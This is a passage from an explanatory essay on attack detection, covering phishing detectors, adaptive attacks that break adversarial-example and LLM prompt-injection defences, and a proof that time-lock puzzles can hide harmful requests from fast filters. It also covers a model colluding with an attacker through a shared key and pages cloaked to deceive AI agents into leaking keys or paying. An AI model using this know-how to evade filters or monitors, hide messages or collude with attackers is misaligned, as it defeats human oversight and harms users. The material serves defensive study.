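The resulting detection rate of 89% needs some caution. Staff found 12 of the 19 attacks, all missing from the incident database, by examining 15,521 alerts from earlier versions of the same detector. An attack that both the database and those versions missed would not be among the 19. The detector's result on the seven attacks in the database, six out of seven, is a fairer figure, though seven attacks are too few to support a precise rate.

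On 100 randomly chosen days, the detector raised a median of seven alerts. It stayed within the budget of ten on 80% of days and raised none on nearly 20%. Ten alerts a day is a false-positive rate of about 0.004%.

Ho and colleagues also gave the same features to three standard anomaly-detection methods, tuned to perform as well as possible.

| Method | Attacks found at 10 alerts a day | Alerts a day needed to find 17 |
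|---|---|---|
| Directed Anomaly Scoring | 17 of 19 | 10 |
| Kernel density estimation | 4 of 19 | 91 |
| Gaussian mixture models | 4 of 19 | 147 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 3 of 19 | 2,455 |

The best of the standard methods used many of the alerts it was allowed for hijacked accounts on employees who lived far from the laboratory and always logged in from their home cities. These logins were routine for them, though few colleagues lived in those cities.

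### Why it worked

Most of the features describe things that an attacker cannot change by rewriting the email. To give a link a good reputation, he has to get his page onto a site that employees already visit. That is harder than setting up a new site, and employees might find it odd if a video service asked for their work password. To build a sender's reputation, he has to send mail from the false identity for days beforehand, and each message gives somebody a chance to report it. An attack made for one organisation tends to use both a site and a sender that its employees have rarely seen, and the detector treats that combination as evidence of an attack.

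Because attacks were so rare, almost all of the detector's alerts were still false alarms. A budget of ten alerts a day over the 1,232-day test would produce about 12,300 alerts, including 17 attacks, or roughly one in 700. By Axelsson's reasoning, the analysts should have stopped paying attention, but the budget kept the work small enough that the false alarms mattered less. Staff could dismiss over 98% of alerts in about two seconds each by looking at the subject, sender and link, because a subject line such as "Never Lose Your Keys, Wallet, or Purse Again!" plainly wasn't spear-phishing. The rest took about 30 seconds each, so one analyst could clear a month's alerts in under 15 minutes.

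Over the whole test, that comes to about ten hours of work. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one successful attack on another large organisation compromised seven accounts, took more than 2,000 hours of staff time and cost an estimated $73,500. If an attack on the laboratory had taken a similar amount of staff time, preventing it would have saved many times the hours the analysts spent.

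### Where it falls short

The detector raises an alert only after an employee has clicked a link, when they may already be typing a password. Ho and colleagues suggest calculating the score when the email arrives and showing a warning page before a risky link opens. They estimate that the median employee would have seen two such pages over the whole period. They did not test whether employees would heed the warnings.

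The method also needs records from the whole organisation. Three months of history worked as well as six, but with only one month the detector missed one more attack and the median rose to 18 alerts a day, because too many senders and sites looked new. The detector could not register clicks made outside the laboratory's network or visits to encrypted sites, which are now the norm. Because the budget is fixed, several suspicious campaigns on one day can push another out of the ranking.

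Attackers can sometimes easily exploit another sender's good reputation, as the Dropbox case shows. Luo and colleagues found that over a third of the phishing emails in their data came from highly reputable networks, including those of Amazon and Microsoft. Blocking these networks would also block a vast amount of legitimate mail.

The false invoice sent to the packaging company contains no link, so this detector would never score it. The company could apply the same idea by checking only emails that ask it to change a supplier's bank details. It may get only a few of these a month, so an employee can examine every one.

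Ho reports that both the laboratory and Facebook have since built detectors based on this work and caught real attacks with them. Fewer replications have been published. *Detecting lateral spear phishing attacks in organisations* applied a similar scoring method, also without labelled attacks, to several years of email from volunteers at one institute and found two hijacked accounts that nobody had known about. But the paper claims only a false-positive rate below 1%, and a rate near 1% would be far too high for the Berkeley laboratory.

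*Hopper* (2021) extended the approach to attackers who have already broken in and are moving between a company's computers. It detected 94.5% of realistic attack scenarios in 15 months of login records, with a false-positive rate of 0.12%.

### Phishing from hijacked accounts

The Berkeley data included only two attacks from hijacked accounts. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) studied this kind of attack in 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations. Its detector used only past emails, because many organisations don't keep the network logs that the earlier detector needed.

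There were now enough reported attacks to train a classifier. Its main features were the popularity of the least-known website linked in the email, the number of recipients, how closely those recipients matched a group that an employee had written to in the past month, and whether the text contained any of about 150 phrases common in phishing. The researchers trained it on emails sent at 52 organisations between April and June 2018, then tested it on the next four months of emails from those organisations and 40 others.

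The detector found 96 of the 110 known incidents in the test period, including 49 that no user had reported. It raised 316 false alarms on 87.4 million emails, a rate of about 0.00036%. Precision was 23.3%, meaning nearly one alert in four was real. Of the 92 organisations, 44 had no false alarms.

These results are much better than one in 700, partly because the false-positive rate was about a tenth of the earlier one. The base rate was also higher, at about one incident per 800,000 emails, compared with one known campaign per 20 million at Berkeley. The researchers chose 23 of the organisations because those organisations had reported such attacks, so precision would probably be lower in an average company.

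Most of these attacks were not single-use, however. In the training data, 95% of the hijacked accounts had sent phishing to at least 25 people, and the number of recipients became the second most important feature in the classifier. Only 7% of attacks used a message tailored to its target. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their known incidents over-represent attacks with many recipients, and that narrowly targeted ones may have gone unreported. An attacker could also evade the detector by writing to fewer people. This leaves fewer chances of fooling somebody and may make the attack unprofitable, but an attacker who wants one particular colleague's password needs to write only to that colleague.

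## How attackers adapt to a known detector

An attacker who writes to fewer people to evade a phishing detector is meeting a condition that the detector has added to his task. Without a detector, he needs an input x that makes the model f give the answer he wants, t:

f(x) = t

With a detector D in front of the model, he needs an input that fools both:

f(x) = t and D(x) = pass

A detector can make the attacker's search harder because it catches some of the inputs that fool the model f. How much harder depends on how many inputs still fool f and evade the detector, and on how easily the attacker can find one. A trial that uses attacks written only to fool f doesn't measure either of these factors.

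### Ten detectors, then thirteen defences

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of altered images, taken from seven papers, by trying to fool each detector and the model it protected at the same time. One detector was built into a network that sorts handwritten digits. Its designers added an eleventh label, "adversarial", to the usual ten and trained the network to use it on altered images. The detector flagged 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about the extra label. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the network with eleven labels. The attack succeeded every time, and the changes it made were only about 10% larger on average.

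Another detector was a separate network, so Carlini and Wagner first had to combine it with the classifier. Let Z₁ to Z_N be the classifier's scores for its N labels, and let Z_D be the detector's score, which is above 0 when it flags the image. They added one more label, with the score:

score(N + 1) = (Z_D + 1) × the largest of Z₁, …, Z_N

When the detector flags an image, the multiplier is above 1 and the extra label gets the highest score. Otherwise, an ordinary label does. The classifier and detector together therefore behave like a single classifier, and any image that an attack program pushes into an ordinary label has also passed the detector. This detector had caught 98% of attacks by an attacker unaware of it, but it too caught none of the attacks made this way.

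Against an attacker with full knowledge, five of the ten detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Keeping a detector's parameters secret didn't protect it either, because an image that fools a substitute network often fools the real one too.

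*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) says that designers should finish a defence and then attack it using everything they know about it. If they change the defence afterwards, they should attack the new version too. They should also run several attacks and count the defence as failing on an image if any of them works, because two attacks may each fool the model on a different half of the images, which makes it vulnerable on all of them.

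Designers took up the advice, and the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then got past all thirteen of the recent defences they examined from leading conferences. Designers had often tested their defences with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than the designers' and used well-known tools, but each needed tailoring by hand, and no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences.

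Several of the thirteen defenses try to detect attacks by looking for odd patterns in the numbers a network computes internally. An attacker can evade such a detector by choosing an ordinary photograph of something else and altering the attack image until the network computes nearly the same internal numbers for both, which leaves few odd patterns to detect.

### A proof that detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

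Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, ignoring computing time, flagging an altered image is not much easier than working out what it originally showed.

The proof requires a distance d between images, such as the largest change to any one pixel. The distance must be the same in both directions and must satisfy the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), so going from a to c through b is never shorter than going directly.

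Let g be a model with a built-in detector, so that for any image it returns either a label or "reject". Take a clean image x whose true label is y. The model g is robust on x at distance ε if:

- g(x) = y, so it accepts the clean image and labels it correctly; and
- for every image z with d(x, z) ≤ ε, g(z) is either y or "reject".

From g, Tramèr builds a classifier h that has no option to reject. Given an image z, h works as follows:

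1. If g accepts z, return g(z).
2. If g rejects z, search the images within ε/2 of z for one that g accepts. Call it z′ and return g(z′). If there is no such image, return a label at random.

The claim is that if g is robust on x at distance ε, then h correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x.

*Proof.* Take any z with d(x, z) ≤ ε/2. The search in step 2 cannot fail, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and g accepts x. So h returns g(z′) for some accepted image z′ within ε/2 of z. (If g accepts z straight away, z′ is simply z.) By the triangle inequality:

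d(x, z′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, z′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Since z′ is within ε of x, and g is robust on x at that distance, g(z′) must be either y or "reject". But g accepted z′, so g(z′) = y, and h returns the correct label. ∎

The argument applies to each clean image separately, so if g is robust at distance ε on 90% of images, h is robust at distance ε/2 on at least 90%. On clean images, h is at least as accurate as g because it copies every label g gives. The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

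Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be converted into a model with a detector that is robust at ε. With unlimited computing time, the option to reject inputs therefore exactly doubles the distance a model can withstand.

This lets researchers check claims about detectors against results for classifiers, which have been tested more rigorously. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than the state of the art. One detector's reported results were equivalent to 75% robustness on small colour photographs at a distance of 2.9. By the proof, that implies a classifier with 75% robustness at 1.45, but the best known classifier had only 30% at that distance. In another case, the claimed distance was much larger than the average gap between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an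 attacker could turn a 3 into an 8 and stay within it.

The claims were inflated mainly because most designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Designers who prove their figures mathematically can't make this mistake, and their results fit the theorem closely. One such detector was robust on 37% of images at a given distance, and a comparable classifier was robust on 39% at half that distance.

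The theorem does not prove that the 12 claims are false. The search in step 2 is computationally infeasible for a neural network, so nobody can run h, and a fast robust detector might exist even if no fast classifier could match it. Tramèr argues that a shortage of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does, and h needs no more data than g. This is a judgement about current methods, but a reasonable one, because stronger attacks have since broken a number of these detectors.

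The proof also covers only changes of limited size under a true distance measure. It does not cover printed patches, because the usual way of measuring a patch violates the triangle inequality. Free text fits even less well. The number of edited characters between two emails is a true distance, but an attacker can write a false invoice from scratch, with no limit on the edits. Changing a few digits of an account number is also enough to make a genuine invoice fraudulent, so no model could correctly give the same answer to everything within that distance. For language models, the evidence therefore has to come from experiments.

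### Twelve defences for language models

The largest such experiment appeared in October 2025. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.
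- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text for the main model.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker is supposed not to know about.

In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposes an input, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the better attempts to write new ones. In the version used against AI agents, a language model wrote the new inputs and had up to 800 queries per scenario. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

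The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though most of their designers had reported rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for instance, let through 2% of a standard set of attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, the best individual in 75%, and the participants together in all 29.

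The four detectors faced scenarios from AgentDojo, a test suite in which an agent does office tasks and comes across planted instructions. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Detector | Standard attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
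| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Adding a detector raised the median number of queries the attacker needed from 13 to between 21 and 46, excluding scenarios in which the attack never succeeded. An automated program can send 46 queries very quickly. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent using it completed about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

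When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, the standard attack never worked, even without a detector. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a detector, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. The other two detectors did not lower the success rate. Anyone who had tested only the standard attack would have concluded that this agent was safe without a detector.

Many of the successful inputs read like routine office notices, so a detector could not have flagged them without also flagging many real notices. Stacking several detectors did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

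The result for MELON gives some idea of how much it helps to keep a detector's design secret. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON treats the action as prompted by the text the agent was reading rather than by the user. With one model, the search program got past MELON in 76% of scenarios without any information about its design. When the researchers supplied the design, the rate rose to 95%, because the program learned to write inputs that had different effects in the two runs.

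### Success on one attempt and on many

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now report results on attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company that runs prompt-injection contests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

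OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates that GPT-6 Astra's attack success rate within 15 attempts is 8.5%, based on 1,810 attacks, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic measured 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two companies' tests evidently differ, and Opus 5's 2.0% is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%. Opus 5 let through a tenth as many attacks as GPT-5.6 Sol in Anthropic's test, and Astra let through a little under a third as many in OpenAI's.

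Some of OpenAI's improvement probably comes from training the model against its automated attacker, whereas several of the defences broken in 2025 were trained on a fixed set of examples. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, only training against attacks that keep adapting has produced real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an internal OpenAI test, up from 96.23%, but the attacks came from the same family of automated attackers that OpenAI uses for training, so the result may not hold for other kinds of attack.

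Results also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Browser agents have since improved. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but if attacks could succeed in 2% of such scenarios, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no successes in 129.

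A simple formula connects the rates for one attempt and for many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts will succeed at least once 63% of the time. This calculation can differ greatly from measured rates. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

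| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, using a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate in every row, most likely because the scenarios are not equally difficult. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The average for one attempt is 5%, from which the formula predicts 99.4% after 100 attempts. The true figure is 50%, because more attempts don't help in the scenarios where the attack never works. The formula also overestimates success when the attacker repeats much the same attack, since whatever stopped it the first time will probably stop it again.

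Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. If he learns from each failure, p rises, and a formula based on his first attempt underestimates his overall chance of success. The search program in the 2025 experiment improved in this way.

An attacker can also spread his attempts over many victims. If he sends one email to each of 1,000 companies and each has a 0.2% chance of working, he will average two successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. Every email can be different if he can write 1,000 of them with little effort.

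### Attackers with one live attempt

An attacker who writes a single-use input may have only one attempt, at one company, and no feedback until the payment succeeds or fails. He is in a much weaker position than the attackers in the 2025 experiment. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran, and the search program received the detector's confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that took.

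Even with that help, most individual attempts failed. Depending on the model behind the agent, between 1.0% and 23.8% of contestants' submissions succeeded against PromptGuard, and between 0.0% and 32.5% against Protect AI. These rates are only a rough guide to how often a first try would succeed, because contestants who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions to win a prize. Still, a single attempt is much less likely to succeed than the 90% success rates suggest. At the rate measured for Opus 5, 499 of 500 single attempts would fail, and a failed attempt may alert the target.

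This reassurance holds only if the attacker has had no practice. Of the four detectors in the experiment, only Model Armor is proprietary, so an attacker can run the other three on his own computer and use them to screen inputs to a rented copy of the model his victim uses. He can make his 21 or 46 attempts there and send only the one that worked. The company then receives a single email from an attacker who has had nearly all the feedback that the search program had. The MemGhost email tool was rehearsed offline in much the same way.

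The one-attempt figures in the newest system cards don't fully account for such practice. The attacks used on Astra came from contests in the first months of 2026, well before its release in September, so probably no one had tuned them to that model. Results for Opus 4.8 show how much the choice of attacker may matter. Single attempts against it succeeded 0.5% of the time in the Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reported that when an adaptive attack program targeted it in a coding environment, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The two tests used different tasks, so adaptation may explain only part of the gap.

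The man writing to the packaging company can't be sure that his practice copy matches its real system, because he doesn't know what instructions it has given its assistant, what other filters its mail passes through or where it has set their thresholds. Each difference makes an input that worked in rehearsal less likely to work live. If the company has trained a private detector on its own mail, he must build a substitute or send test messages to the real one, and those messages leave a record that the company can search. None of these experiments measured how often a rehearsed input succeeds on its first live attempt against a detector that the attacker has never seen. Until one does, the company should expect more risk if it buys the same assistant and filter as everyone else, because the attacker can buy them too.

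## What a filter cannot tell from the input alone

Keeping a detector private makes it harder for attackers to test their inputs against it, but doesn't give the detector the information it needs to judge an email. A filter may have the whole input but too little time to work out how the protected model will respond to it. It may lack an outside fact that separates an honest request from a fraudulent one. Or it may inspect something other than what the model will read. These problems need different remedies. For example, a bigger filter won't help a company that needs its supplier's real phone number to verify a request.

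### Too little time to decode the input

Every input passes through both the filter and the model, so companies want the filter to be much faster and cheaper than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no such filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The difficulty here is entirely one of computing time, which Tramèr's theorem about altered images leaves out.

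The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way of sending messages to the future. It has three properties:

- Making a puzzle is quick, even if solving it will take a very large number of steps, t.
- Anyone can solve it by doing about t steps of work.
- Extra computers don't help much, because the steps have to follow one another. For some ε below 1, nobody who does at most t^ε steps in sequence can do noticeably better than guess which of two possible solutions a puzzle contains.

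To make the 1996 puzzle, the maker multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a random number r. The solution is:

s = r^(2^t) mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. A solver who has only n and r must square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on, t times. The maker knows p and q, so he can first replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after dividing by (p − 1)(q − 1).

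For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so n = 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder, 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. The shortcut saves little work here, and anyone can factor 77. But if the primes are hundreds of digits long and t is a billion, the maker still finishes almost at once, while the solver must square a billion times.

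A puzzle pasted into an email would look like a long string of random digits, which a filter could easily flag. Ball and colleagues hide it in ordinary text instead. A language model writes by choosing each next word at random according to a list of probabilities, so every text it produces depends on a sequence of random bits. The attacker supplies those bits himself:

1. He makes a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request.
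2. He encodes the puzzle and the encrypted request as a string of bits, R, that looks random.
3. He runs a generator of innocent prompts, G, and feeds it R wherever it would normally draw random bits. The result reads like any other prompt from G.
4. The protected model, M′, works backwards from the text to recover R, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If it finds no harmful request, it answers the visible prompt as usual.

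A filter could recover R too, but without solving the puzzle it could not tell R from random bits. A useful filter must let through the innocent prompts from G, so it will also let through almost the same share of the attacker's prompts.

The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The innocent prompts have high entropy, meaning that they vary enough for their random choices to carry a puzzle. An assistant that accepted only ten fixed commands would fall outside the theorem.
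- The attacker and the model both have G, or a good approximation to it. Ball and colleagues think this is easy to satisfy for a chatbot with millions of users.
- The model is a suitable one. The proof takes an ordinary model and adds the decoding steps, the time to carry them out and a list of harmful requests to recognise. The hidden message is very short, in effect a number that picks one entry from the list.
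- Time-lock puzzles exist. The formal proof relies on the 1996 version, and nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no shortcut, though decades of experience suggest it. A quantum computer could break that version. Newer puzzles may resist one, but Ball and colleagues leave extending the proof to them for future work.
- The filter is much faster than the model. As a rough illustration, if ε were ½ and the puzzle took a million steps, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than 1,000 steps. It would not rule out a filter that takes half a million.

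Under these assumptions, the same attacker and model defeat every filter that runs under the time limit, even one whose designers know exactly how M′ works. This does not prove that the filters on today's models fail against ordinary attacks. A normal assistant does not search the wording of its emails for puzzles, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way. They reply that weaknesses once dismissed as artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That example shows that such weaknesses can matter in practice, but it does not show how often they do.

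Less extreme gaps between filter and model are common. LlamaGuard, for example, missed most harmful prompts written in Base64, which many language models can read. Designers can close that gap by training the guard on Base64 or decoding the text first, whereas a time-lock puzzle would stay unreadable until somebody did the computation needed to solve it. Later research has exploited gaps between filter and model in deployed systems.

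The remedy is a stronger monitor that can use as much computation on an input as the model does. If the packaging company ran every email through a monitor as large as its assistant's model, it would pay roughly twice as much to have each email read and wait longer for the result. That may be acceptable for 400 emails a day, but much less so for a provider with millions of users.

Ball and colleagues also object that if the company had a trustworthy monitor as capable as the model, it could use the monitor to do the model's job, and if the monitor were not trustworthy, it would need a monitor of its own. This argument works best when the model itself is suspect, as it is in the proof. The invoice assistant is more likely to be gullible than malicious, and a second copy whose only task is to look for deception might catch something the first missed. However, an email written to deceive one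 copy might also deceive the other.

A stronger monitor would not help if the model had been built to cooperate with the attacker. Ball and colleagues show that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the attacker uses the model's public key, the attacker can write prompts that no filter with realistic computing power can distinguish from innocent ones. Checking the model's answers can also fail. In a case they construct, even a filter with more computing power than the model cannot recognise harmful answers, though their example defines harm in terms of a hidden puzzle.

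They conclude that external filters are not enough and that safeguards need access to the model's internals. A monitor with this access might find the decoded request there without decoding it again. However, a company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot look inside it, so it would have to depend on the provider.

### The same words, honest or fraudulent

The restructuring email that OpenAI published, which worked in half of the tests, contains no code to decipher. To judge it, a reader would need to know whether the company has a "compliance validation system" and whether anybody gave the assistant the authorization claimed in the email. A filter cannot work out these facts with more computation because they are not in the email.

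OpenAI contrasts this email with early prompt injections, which could be as simple as adding direct instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia article. Some companies sell "AI firewalls", filters that label inputs as malicious or ordinary before an agent reads them. According to OpenAI, these filters usually miss fully developed attacks like the restructuring email, because recognising one is as difficult as detecting a lie, "often without necessary context".

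OpenAI gives no detection rates to support this claim, and its example is not the hardest possible case. Colleagues rarely mention what a recipient's software has authorization to do, so a filter could reasonably treat that sentence as suspicious. The false invoice can do without any such sentence. Suppose the packaging supplier writes:

"We have moved to a new bank. Please pay this and all future invoices to account 40718826."

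If the supplier really has moved, this is an ordinary business email. But a fraudster who has hijacked the supplier's mailbox could send the same words from the same address. The only difference is who owns account 40718826, and the email does not contain that information.

A per-input detector D must give both emails the same verdict, because D(x) depends only on x. The same reasoning applies to a whole population of emails. Suppose fraudsters imitate honest requests so well that every possible email x is equally likely to come from either group:

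P(x | fraud) = P(x | honest)

The true-positive rate T is the sum of P(x | fraud) over all the emails that D flags. The false-positive rate F is the sum of P(x | honest) over the same emails. The two sums are equal, so:

T = F

If fraudulent requests look exactly like honest ones, a detector that flags 1% of honest requests also catches only 1% of fraudulent ones, which is no better than flagging emails at random. More training data or a larger model would not change this. Real fraudsters make mistakes, so detectors do better in practice. But someone who has studied one supplier's letters and writes a single email in the same style can get much closer to a perfect imitation than someone who sends the same message to thousands of firms.

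A verified record can supply the missing fact. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported in July 2026 on a test by the security company Zscaler, which had found a fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden text telling AI agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank. Zscaler sent its own agent to the site using 26 language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but none did when the testers supplied the genuine site for comparison.

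The gain is modest because 24 of the 26 models resisted without help. The testers also knew which site was genuine, which a user of a new service may not know.

Zscaler also tested a fake documentation page for a piece of Python software. The page told coding agents to pay about $3 for a licence key, and four of the 26 models paid. Software often requires a licence, so an agent needs to check elsewhere whether the seller is genuine. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested, so there is no sign that the page tricked any agent outside the test.

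The packaging company can check a request to change bank details by calling the phone number it collected when it first took on the supplier. It can't rely on the number in the email because the fraudster may answer it. If the company receives four such requests a month and each call takes 15 minutes, checking them all takes an hour of staff time and delays the payments somewhat.

Keeping the record reliable is harder. Somebody must update it when a supplier moves, and a new supplier has no history to check against. If the assistant can change the stored details because an email asks it to, one successful deception will corrupt the record the company uses to judge the next email. An automatic filter that consults these records needs access to them, so the company has another system holding sensitive data to protect. Some claims can't be checked against any record, which is one reason OpenAI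 also limits what a deceived agent can do.

### A different page for the agent

A filter may also inspect different content from what the assistant reads. Suppose the false invoice arrives as a link instead of an attachment. The company's mail filter opens the link and receives an invoice with the supplier's usual account number. A minute later, the assistant opens the same link and receives an invoice with the fraudster's account number. The filter can judge its own copy correctly and still let the attack through.

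This technique is called cloaking. *AI Agent Traps* (2026), a survey by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes its traditional form, in which a website shows security scanners a harmless page and people a malicious one. An attacker targeting AI agents can show the harmless page to both scanners and people, and the malicious one to agents. The attacker can have the server choose a version for each visitor, or send everyone a harmless file and add the trap while the page loads. In the second case, a scanner that downloads only the first file will miss the trap.

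Hidden text is a different problem because a filter that reads a page's code can find text that people cannot see on the screen. On the fake sites that Zscaler found, the attackers had placed instructions outside the visible part of the page.

A server has to recognise an agent before it can cloak a page. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) lists several signs it can use. The visitor's browser may indicate that software is controlling it, the connection may come from a data centre, or the mouse may move unnaturally. Some companies also publish the names their agents use.

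These clues can be very reliable when combined. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) used timing, network and behavioural data from a test website to train a classifier that told AI agents, ordinary crawlers and people apart with 100% accuracy. The method is meant to help websites stop unwanted copying, but attackers could use it too. The test covered six agent frameworks. Agents that tried to disguise themselves might be harder to recognise.

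Recognising an agent by name alone is less reliable. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) found that some chatbots fetch pages under their own names while others use generic browser names. Many chatbots also seem to take text from search-engine results instead of visiting the website.

Zychlinski tested the whole attack on a small internal website. Human visitors saw ordinary documentation for programmers. When the server detected an AI agent, it instead sent a page that required the agent to identify itself with a secret key stored on the user's computer, and gave the command for retrieving the key. The attack succeeded against Cursor, an AI coding tool, running in turn on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This shows that the attack is feasible, but the test used only one page and models from 2025, so it gives no useful estimate of how often such attacks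 would work now.

The clearest measured case on a public website is a commercial one, described by the software developer Schmalbach (August 2026) in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*. He repeatedly requested the same article from TIME magazine's website, changing only the name his software sent to identify itself.

| Name given | What the server returned |
|---|---|
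| Chrome, Safari or Googlebot | The normal web page, about 303,000 bytes |
| ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot or OAI-SearchBot | A plain-text version, 13,409 bytes |
| GPTBot or ChatGPT-User | A refusal |

Most of the difference in size comes from layout, images and scripts, but some of TIME's pages also differed in content. When Schmalbach posed as ClaudeBot to request a list of inventions, he received questions and answers, labelled as sponsored, that promoted Ally Bank. The bank did not appear in the version for people.

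Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, independently examined the same system using live requests. Digiday reported that TIME and its advertising partner, Mobian, openly describe these as ads for AI agents. This was not an attack, but a scanner that identified itself as Chrome or Googlebot would never have received the text that some AI systems were reading.

No one knows how often criminals cloak pages for agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but warns that the archive would miss this kind of cloaking, because a malicious site could send the archive's crawler a harmless page. So a low count in such a survey is weak evidence that cloaking is rare.

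The most direct remedy is to put the filter between the browser and the model, so that it checks the exact copy of the fully loaded page that the model is about to read. If the filter downloaded the page again instead, the server could send it a harmless version.

Inspecting each page as the agent opens it slows the agent down. A half-second check would add ten seconds to a 20-page task. A service that inspects a page once and shares its verdict with everyone needs far fewer checks, but the verdict may be wrong for a visitor who receives a different page. Agents also open pages behind a user's login, so the filter will read private information that an outside scanner would not.

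Security companies can instead look for cloaking by visiting each page twice, once as a person and once as an agent, and comparing the results. They would need to allow for legitimate differences, since this test would also flag TIME, which shows agents a different page without meaning to deceive them.

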